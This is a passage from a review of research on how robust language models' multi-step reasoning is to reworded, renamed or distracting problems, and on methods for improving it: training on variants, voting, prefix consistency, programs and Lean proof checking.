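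o3-mini's score is also suspicious. The model had averaged 89% on university questions in atmospheric science but solved only 37% of these short problems, while GPT-4o mini solved 62%. A fault in extracting o3-mini's answers could explain the low score better than a lack of knowledge.

The idea behind *IsoSci* is still useful, but checked answers and repeated runs would make it a much stronger test. Knowledge surely matters for some variants, such as a question that replaces a generic drug name with a brand name. But a lack of knowledge doesn't explain subtracting five kiwis from a total because they are small.

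### Counting cities and counting chemicals

Counting requires almost no knowledge, and the method is the same whatever the items are. Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (2026), in *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance*, gave four models lists of addresses, chemicals, cities, people's names, phone numbers or emojis, and asked how many items each contained. A vertical bar separated the items, and the lists had no duplicates or irrelevant content.

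The researchers measured the gap in accuracy between the kind of item a model counted best and the kind it counted worst. They repeated the test with a prompt that named the separator, and again with a tag around every item:

| Model | Basic task | Separator named | Items tagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41 points | 40 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24 | 24 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14 | 9 | 2.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 6 | 12.5 | 7.5 |

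According to the paper's abstract, frontier models vary by over 40%, but on the basic task this is true only of o3. Some of the smaller gaps between a model's best and worst scores could be due to chance. All the figures are multiples of 1/80 before rounding, which suggests that each model was given 80 lists for each kind of item. With that many lists, even a model that counted all six kinds equally well, with about 50% accuracy, would have an average gap of about 14 points. The gaps for o3 and Claude are too large to be explained by chance.

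For those two models, the controls rule out the simplest explanation, that they can't tell where one item ends and the next begins. Another control, meant to test whether long names were the problem, is less convincing. Ríos-García and colleagues gave every list the same number of tokens, and the gap grew for every model except o3. But when the number of tokens is fixed, a list of shorter names must contain more items, which makes it harder to count.

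With more reasoning effort, o3's accuracy hardly changed and its gap tended to widen. The paper also reports that models with higher average accuracy had larger gaps, but with only four models this may be an artifact, since a model that miscounts nearly every list cannot have a large gap.

The researchers attribute the differences to the meaning of the items. Scrambling the tokens within each item changed accuracy even though the number of items stayed the same, which fits that view. But scrambled text is also unfamiliar, and city names are more common in ordinary writing than chemical names. The experiment therefore shows that content matters, but not whether meaning or familiarity is responsible. Further training on data unrelated to counting changed which items a model counted well, so the pattern seems to depend on what the model has learned rather than on its architecture.

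If even counting depends on what the items are, renaming the objects in a problem could plausibly cause errors in steps that don't depend on their names. But the effect on whole problems is usually much smaller than 41 points. In competition mathematics, renaming lowers most models' scores by only a few points, perhaps because few solutions require counting a long list accurately.

### Tracing failures inside the network

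The explanations so far consider only a model's inputs and outputs, but researchers can also examine the internal computation of open-weight models. A model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Researchers can compare the hidden states for a problem and its variant to find where the two computations diverge.

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, compared how three small models processed 677 school problems and altered versions of them. Half of the altered versions used new names, and the other half had the numbers written differently, for example "5 dollars" for "$5". At each layer, the researchers read off the token the model would have predicted if it had stopped there. For problems the model failed, the predictions for the two versions diverged two or three layers earlier, on average, than for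 the others.

They then tried to repair 60 failures per model by patching. They ran the model on the original problem, saved its hidden states, and copied some of them into the run on the variant, one layer at a time. If the answer became correct, the copied states contained what the variant run was missing.

| Model | Lost with new names | Lost with new number format | Repaired by patching | Repaired by a general correction |
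|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 43 of 60 | 12.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 3 of 60 | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 0 of 60 | 7.2% |

Patching repaired most of Llama's failures but almost none of Mistral's or Qwen's. Han and colleagues call Llama's failures localized, Mistral's distributed and Qwen's entangled. Patching can help find a fault, but it is not a practical repair because it needs a run in which the model has already solved the original problem.

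The last column shows the results without that help. The researchers averaged the difference between the hidden states of originals and variants, then added this average to every variant as a correction. This repaired 12.2% of Llama's failures and fewer of the other models'. Retraining a few selected layers did no better, and editing Qwen's weights directly made it slightly worse. The researchers say their three categories predict how hard a failure is to repair, but each category contains only one model, so the differences could have other causes.

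Mistral's loss in the number-format group is huge for such a small edit. The percentages are shares of all the problems, so the model must have solved at least 63% of the originals in that group and then failed 63% of the group when "$5" became "5 dollars". Strict grading might explain part of the loss, if models that read "5 dollars" more often answered "18 dollars" where the key has "18". In that case, some of the failures that the researchers traced through the network would not be failures of reasoning.

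*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) studies a model that compares 9.8 and 9.11 wrongly in some prompt formats. Transplanting attention patterns at one layer corrected the answer in all 1,000 trials. This shows that a dependence on format can have a precise location in the model, although every trial tested the same error.

### Where an irrelevant clause does its damage

A larger study looked at distractors. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, examined Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, as it solved school problems. They found that the hidden states change in character at four points. Applied to the slope problem, the stages would be these:

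| By layer | What the model has done | In the slope problem |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | Dropped the details of the story | Something slides down a slope and along a rough floor |
| 36 | Chosen the operations | L sin θ / μ |
| 40 | Put in the numbers | 5 × sin 30° / 0.25 |
| 80 | Calculated the answer | 10 |

Qu and Gomes looked for the stage at which distractors cause errors by pairing each problem containing a distractor with a version in which a more neutral clause mentioned the same numbers. When the model solved only the neutral version, they copied hidden states from that run into the run on the distractor version. Copying before layer 22 almost completely restored the probability of the correct answer, but by layer 36 it had only a tenth of that effect. The model had therefore selected the wrong operations between those layers. This fits the kiwi problem, where the models' only mistake was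 an unnecessary subtraction.

Each layer contains many attention heads, units that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Qu and Gomes looked for heads in this band that responded to the irrelevant clause, and sorted them by whether they made the model more or less likely to start using it. They then doubled the output of each group on problems the model had failed, and switched the same heads off on problems it could solve:

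| Heads | Failures repaired by doubling | Correct answers kept after switching off |
|---|---|---|
| 134 that discourage using the clause | 51% | 47% |
| 163 that encourage using it | 33% | 6% |
| Both groups together | 45% | 2% |
| 135 random heads from other layers | 19% | 98% |

Doubling the random heads, which served as a control, repaired 19% of the failures even though nothing connects those heads with the distractor. Almost any disturbance will therefore turn some wrong answers into right ones. Han and colleagues report no such control for their repairs of 5% to 12%, so those repairs could be no better than chance.

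51% is a real improvement over this control, and the damage from switching the heads off shows that the model needs them to solve problems at all. When both groups were off, 91% of a sample of the resulting errors involved the wrong operations, compared with 10% when random heads were off. But doubling the heads labelled as encouraging the model to use the clause also repaired more failures than doubling random ones. The labels therefore capture only part of what these heads do, as Qu and Gomes acknowledge. The random heads came from other layers, so the comparison can't show whether the selected heads matter more than other heads in the same layers.

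This is the best evidence so far on where a distractor disrupts the model's reasoning. It doesn't explain why the model learned to respond to the clause, though a habit of using every number in a problem remains a plausible reason.

### A mathematical limit on the effect of rewording

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, take a theoretical approach. They represent a problem as a list of numbers x, and the state of the reasoning after step k as another list, hₖ. Each step calculates a new state from the previous one and the problem:

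hₖ = f(hₖ₋₁, x), starting from h₀ = 0

Rewording the problem changes x by an amount δ, and the state after k steps then differs by εₖ. The researchers assume that f is smooth in a specific sense, called Lipschitz continuity. A step passes on at most γ times any difference in the previous state, and adds at most C times the difference in the problem. Writing ‖ ‖ for the size of a difference,

‖εₖ‖ ≤ γ‖εₖ₋₁‖ + C‖δ‖

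If γ is below 1, old differences fade. But the model uses the altered problem again at every step, which adds a new difference each time. Repeating the inequality over K steps leads to the paper's main result:

‖ε_K‖ ≤ [Aγᴷ + C(1 − γᴷ)/(1 − γ)] × ‖δ‖

Here A is the most the first step can magnify a change. As K grows, γᴷ shrinks towards zero, and the upper bound on the effect approaches C/(1 − γ) times the size of the original change.

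Wang and colleagues conclude that more reasoning steps reduce the effect of a change but can never remove it. Neither claim follows from the formula. Both runs start from the same empty state, so A can't be larger than C, which means the formula's upper limit on the effect rises with the number of steps. With A = C = 1 and γ = 0.5, the limit is 1.5 after one step, 1.75 after two and 1.875 after three, approaching 2. Because this is only an upper limit, the actual effect may still be zero, as it should be when a block becomes a crate.

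The formula does guarantee that small enough changes are harmless. If the answer stays the same whenever the final state moves by no more than R, then any change no larger than R(1 − γ)/C leaves the answer unchanged, however long the reasoning. With the same values and R = 0.1, this covers changes up to 0.05. Larger changes may or may not alter the answer.

The claim that longer reasoning helps therefore rests on the paper's experiments. These mostly used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and varied the instructions that came with each problem, not the problem itself. Answers generally varied less when the chain of thought had more steps. When the researchers told the models to use between 1 and 16 steps, the variation fell and then levelled off. That is consistent with a lasting effect, but 16 steps is few for current reasoning models.

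The mathematical model also differs greatly from a real language model. It assumes that γ is below 1, and the researchers checked this by fitting their formula to the data, treating the upper limit as the exact effect. For Qwen3-8B, the fitted γ was about 0.75 on competition mathematics and 0.015 on graduate-level science questions. Since γ is supposed to be a fixed property of the model, such different values suggest that the formula describes the data poorly.

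The smoothness assumption also excludes the sudden jumps that can occur when a real model chooses tokens. If a model gives "sin" a probability of 51% and "cos" 49%, and always picks the likelier one, a tiny change in wording can reverse the choice and move the answer from 10 m to 17.3 m. The assumption also leaves out the earlier steps, which a real model can reread.

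## What makes multi-step reasoning more robust?

When a model chooses between "sin" and "cos" by a tiny difference in probability, training can widen the difference, a majority vote over repeated runs can correct a wrong choice, and other software can detect the mistake. Researchers have measured the benefits of each method, mostly on mathematics problems and small models.

### Training on altered problems

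A model can get the right answer to the slope problem with the wrong method. Because the sine of 30 degrees is 0.5, a model that always halves the length of the slope, whatever its angle, still gets 10 m. Reinforcement learning that checks only the final answer will reward this shortcut. If the training also includes a 20 m slope at 37 degrees, the correct answer is about 12.04 m, but the shortcut still gives 10 m and earns no reward.

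*AdaR* (Lai, Geng and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to 9,000 school problems. A large model turned each problem into a template and its solution into a short program. Software then changed each number by up to 500%, and the program calculated the new answer. The researchers kept a variant only if the program reproduced the original answer and a mathematical language model produced the same new answer. These checks removed impossible variants, such as choosing 20 items from a set of 10.

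They trained three small models on these variants and compared them with models that had ordinary reinforcement learning on 9,000 unaltered problems. These are the scores on *GSM-Symbolic*, the school problems with new names and numbers:

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Trained on unaltered problems | Trained on variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 74.3% | 81.3% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 61.7% | 74.8% | 76.6% |
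| Llama 3 8B | 60.0% | 67.1% | 74.0% |

For DeepSeekMath, most of the gain came from reinforcement learning itself. But training on variants narrowed the gap between ordinary GSM8K problems and altered ones for all three models. For Qwen, the gap was 5.6 points after ordinary reinforcement learning and 2.1 after training on variants.

On problems with two extra conditions that change the calculation, Qwen scored 73.2% after training on variants that all share one method, compared with 64.7% after ordinary training. This eases the concern that such variants could teach a model to keep using the method when a small change makes it wrong.

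### Training on the abstract form

*AbstRaL* (Gao, Bosselut and colleagues, 2025) teaches models to solve problems in symbols. Another model replaces the useful numbers with symbols, the trained model writes a solution in those symbols, and an equation solver puts the numbers back in. For the slope problem, the trained model would have to produce L sin θ / μ, which holds for any length of slope. During training, the model receives one reward if its formula gives the right answer and another based on how closely the formula matches a reference.

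These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GSM8K problems and five kinds of variant, with the three kinds of number change averaged into one column:

| Training | Original | New numbers | Reworded | With a distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 91.8% | 84.1% | 90.5% | 76.3% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 93.4% | 86.0% | 90.4% | 81.5% |
| Abstract form | 89.2% | 89.1% | 89.9% | 82.3% |

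After abstract training, changing the numbers in a problem no longer lowered the score. Accuracy on problems with distractors also rose by 6 points, although the method does not add distractors to the training problems. However, ordinary reinforcement learning achieved almost as much, and the difference of 0.8 points on 1,319 problems could easily be chance. The gap between original problems and those with distractors was smaller after abstract training mainly because the model did worse on the originals.

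A model with only half a billion parameters benefited more. Its accuracy on problems with distractors rose from 22.7% to 36.5%, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 15.2%.

The benefit with distractors seems to come from the layout of the training solutions. Each solution first lists the sub-questions and then quotes the facts each step uses. When Gao and colleagues removed these features, the larger model's accuracy with distractors fell from 82.3% to 66.8%, but its accuracy on reworded problems barely changed. Stating which facts a step needs may make the model less likely to use every number in a problem.

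### Do the gains carry over to other changes?

*Seirênes* trains a model to resist misleading hints by having it both write the hints and solve problems with and without them. The reward for writing a hint is the drop it causes in the model's own success rate. If the model solves a problem in 6 of 8 attempts without the hint and 2 of 8 with it, the reward is 6/8 − 2/8 = 0.5.

This training raised the accuracy of the small model Qwen3-4B on *MATH-Perturb* from 83.9% to 88.2%. On the hard changes, which make the original method fail, accuracy rose from 73.9% to 79.1%. These changes differ from the hints the model trained on, so some of the benefit carried over. But its average score on unaltered competition problems also rose by 10 points, so the model may simply have become better at mathematics in general.

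Irrelevant sentences in school problems did about as much harm after training (a drop of 3.1) as before it (3.0). On two sets of general questions with distracting text, the drop shrank from 9.4 to 4.9 on one and from 19.0 to 16.2 on the other.

The method takes a lot of computation because each training problem requires 24 attempted solutions and two hints, while ordinary training used 8 solutions. It still did better than ordinary training when both ran for 40 hours on the same hardware. The models in all three training studies have at most 30 billion parameters, and a leading model whose performance already drops little when a problem is reworded has less to gain.

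### Taking a vote

Someone who can't retrain a model can still run it several times and take the most common answer. Suppose it answers the slope problem with either 10 m or 17.3 m, independently on each run:

| Chance of 10 m on one run | Majority of 5 runs is right | Majority of 25 runs is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | over 99% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |

Voting removes occasional errors, but it makes an error more likely to become the final answer if the model makes it on most runs. For example, if the model always uses the cosine, every run will vote for 17.3 m.

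Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, measured how much voting helps on olympiad-level science problems. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b solved 34% of them on a single run and 50% with voting, which takes the most common answer from many runs. Getting 90% of this improvement took about 107,000 tokens per problem, while getting 99% took 2.5 million. More votes would not have solved the other half of the problems, because the right answer was not the most common one.

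Voting over rewordings can also remove an error that a particular wording causes, such as confusion over a misleading name. It doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake under most wordings. In Bao and colleagues' example of a competition problem in seven wordings, a vote would have chosen the wrong answer.

### Answers that come back

Iwase and colleagues propose prefix consistency, which gives more weight to answers that the model reproduces. They cut each chain of thought after 75% of its tokens and have the model write the rest again. If the model reaches the same answer again, that answer gets a full vote. If the two answers differ, each gets a smaller vote (one eighth in the version that did best on the hardest problems).

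This works because right answers recur more often than wrong ones. On the science problems, gpt-oss-120b reproduced 66% of its right answers and 22% of its wrong ones.

A simple case with only two possible answers shows why this can rescue a right answer that is in the minority. Let π be the chance that the first answer is right, and let r_C and r_W be the chances that a right and a wrong answer come back. When the endings disagree, both answers get the same small vote, which cancels out. Over many runs, the right answer therefore wins if

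π × r_C > (1 − π) × r_W, or equivalently π > r_W / (r_C + r_W)

At the rates above, the right answer needs to come first only about 25% of the time, compared with more than 50% for ordinary voting. The threshold is higher for problems the model rarely solves, because right answers recur less often on them.

Across 20 combinations of model and test, prefix consistency reached nearly the same accuracy as ordinary voting with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens and a maximum of 21 times fewer. It can also raise the final accuracy. On problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, Ministral 3 14B reached about 62% with prefix consistency, compared with 58% with ordinary voting. The method gave no benefit for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 30B on the same problems, where a single run was already right 90% of the time and ordinary voting reached 97%.

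On those examination problems, gpt-oss-120b reproduced 62% of its wrong answers, so a reproduced answer can still be wrong. The method also requires a model that can continue a chain of thought cut off in the middle. Iwase and colleagues used open-weight models, which allow this, but users of the leading commercial models can't see or cut the raw chain.

### A million steps without an error

Voting on complete solutions fails when they are very long, because nearly every run contains an error. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, therefore took a vote at every step. They tested this on the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In the earlier dispute over this puzzle, reasoning models began to fail at around eight disks.

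For each move, GPT-4.1 mini received the strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move. It returned the next move and the new positions. It did not receive the rest of the history, so a long record of earlier moves could not distract it.

The system collected answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers are the same, the right one wins with probability

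pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

The chance of completing the puzzle is this probability raised to the power of 1,048,575. For p = 0.999, roughly the accuracy of the model's shorter answers, the results are:

| Lead required | Error rate per move after voting | Chance of no errors in the whole puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 votes | about 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 votes | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

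With a required lead of three votes, the system completed the puzzle without an error. It needed at least three answers for every move, or more than three million in total. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer puzzle would need only a slightly larger lead.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but a few moves had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. To reduce such cases, the system discarded badly formatted answers and those longer than 750 tokens. About 10% of the answers longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong. Meyerson and colleagues suggest also rewording the prompt between votes to make errors more independent, but leave this to future work.

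Science problems are seldom this easy to divide into steps. The researchers gave the model the strategy, so it never had to decide what the steps should be. In the slope problem, most of the solution is seeing that one should find the height, equate the energies and solve for distance. When Xu and colleagues classified Claude's errors in olympiad physics, about two thirds came from setting up the problem incorrectly. Voting can make this step less reliable. If the model chooses the right approach 40% of the time and the same wrong one otherwise, requiring a three-vote lead reduces its chance of choosing correctly to 23%.

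Votes are also harder to count in science. Under the puzzle's strategy, each position has one correct next move, so software can check whether two answers match exactly. But two correct solutions to the slope problem may start differently, one with energy and the other with speed. The positions of the disks also provide all the information about the puzzle that is needed for the next step. In a derivation, a later step may depend on an assumption made much earlier, such as the absence of friction on the slope, and a model given only the latest result could miss it.

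Meyerson and colleagues have also tried having models divide the problem themselves. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, a task whose correct method is already known.

### Running a program

Older models did considerably better when they wrote a program and let a computer do the arithmetic. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) cites an earlier study that replaced the numbers in school problems with larger ones. Accuracy fell by about 70% when models wrote out their reasoning, but by only 14% when they wrote programs.

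Kutakh tested whether programs still help Claude Haiku 4.5, which makes few arithmetic errors at this level. The model solved 1,000 pairs of original and altered problems from *GSM-Symbolic* by each of three methods:

| Method | Original | Altered | Right only on original | Right only on altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 97.9% | 96.6% | 18 | 5 |
| One program | 97.2% | 95.5% | 31 | 14 |
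| Program run step by step | 96.4% | 95.0% | 25 | 11 |

Programs did not make the model more robust. Written reasoning did slightly better, but the differences between the methods are not statistically significant (p = 0.096). The pairs also come from only 100 templates, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated pairs would.

On one template, the program methods failed 9 of 11 altered versions, while written reasoning failed 2. In this problem, Allan buys some cannoli and "40 fewer" corns than cannoli, which could mean 40 fewer than the cannoli he buys or 40 fewer than all the cannoli he now has. Such failures come from how the sentence is interpreted, which running a program can't correct.

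A computer also carries out a wrong plan exactly as written. In another problem, a man writes two five-page letters a week to each of three friends and takes 6 minutes per page, so he spends 3 × 2 × 5 × 6 = 180 minutes, or 3 hours, a week writing. The step-by-step method gave 6 hours on all eight runs of the original problem. Kutakh suggests that the method also counted the letters he receives. The program ran without an error message, so nothing alerted the model to the mistake.

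Irrelevant information may be a particular problem for models that reason with programs. Kutakh cites another earlier study in which it lowered accuracy by 41% to 44% with programs, compared with 32% to 39% with written reasoning.

Programs can also introduce errors. Python's sine function takes an angle in radians, so a program that enters the slope's angle in degrees, as 30, gets a sine of −0.988 and a stopping distance of −19.8 m. Checking that distances are positive would catch this error.

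Checking units catches other mistakes. If a model fails to cancel gravity and writes d = h/(μg), the result is in seconds squared instead of metres. But sines and cosines have no units, so this check would miss the error that gives 17.3 m. Testing an extreme case, such as an angle of zero, exposes it. A 5 m slope at that angle has no height, so a block at rest should not move, but the cosine formula gives a distance of 5 × 1/0.25 = 20 m.

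### Proof checkers

A proof checker such as Lean is stricter. It takes a theorem and proof written in a formal language and accepts the proof only if every step follows from the premises and earlier results according to fixed rules. Persuasive wording can't make it accept an invalid step, and renaming a variable throughout doesn't change the result.

OpenAI used Lean for its proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991 and which concerns how sharply waves can focus at a typical moment. According to OpenAI's statement, as reported in IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026), its models found a proof for every dimension on 18 October 2026, and the company had a Lean version the next day. OpenAI published both versions. Lean checks the steps, so to be sure that the conjecture is true, a mathematician only has to check that the formal statement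 and its definitions match the original problem.

Lean checks only the formal proof, however, not the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate the difference with the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This factorization is wrong, because at x = 0 it gives −1, while p(0) = 1. When they told the model to put the argument into Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result even though the written proof was still wrong.

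Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can break down in finite time. One estimate in the paper controls a certain number of derivatives of one function using four more derivatives of another, while the closest Lean version uses five more. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. They do not claim the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. But a mathematician who reuses the four-derivative estimate is relying on a result that Lean has not checked.

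OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Bastounis and colleagues argue that no algorithm can guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text, because resolving the ambiguities is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This limits fully automatic translation, but people can still check a particular text.

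Translation matters even more in science, because the written problem describes a physical situation. Suppose the slope has the same friction coefficient as the floor, but the model leaves this out of the formal premises. Lean can then verify a proof that the block stops after 10 m, although the correct distance is 5.67 m. Lean can't detect the mistake because the premises don't include friction on the slope. Having a second model translate the description independently might reveal the omission, unless it leaves out the same detail.
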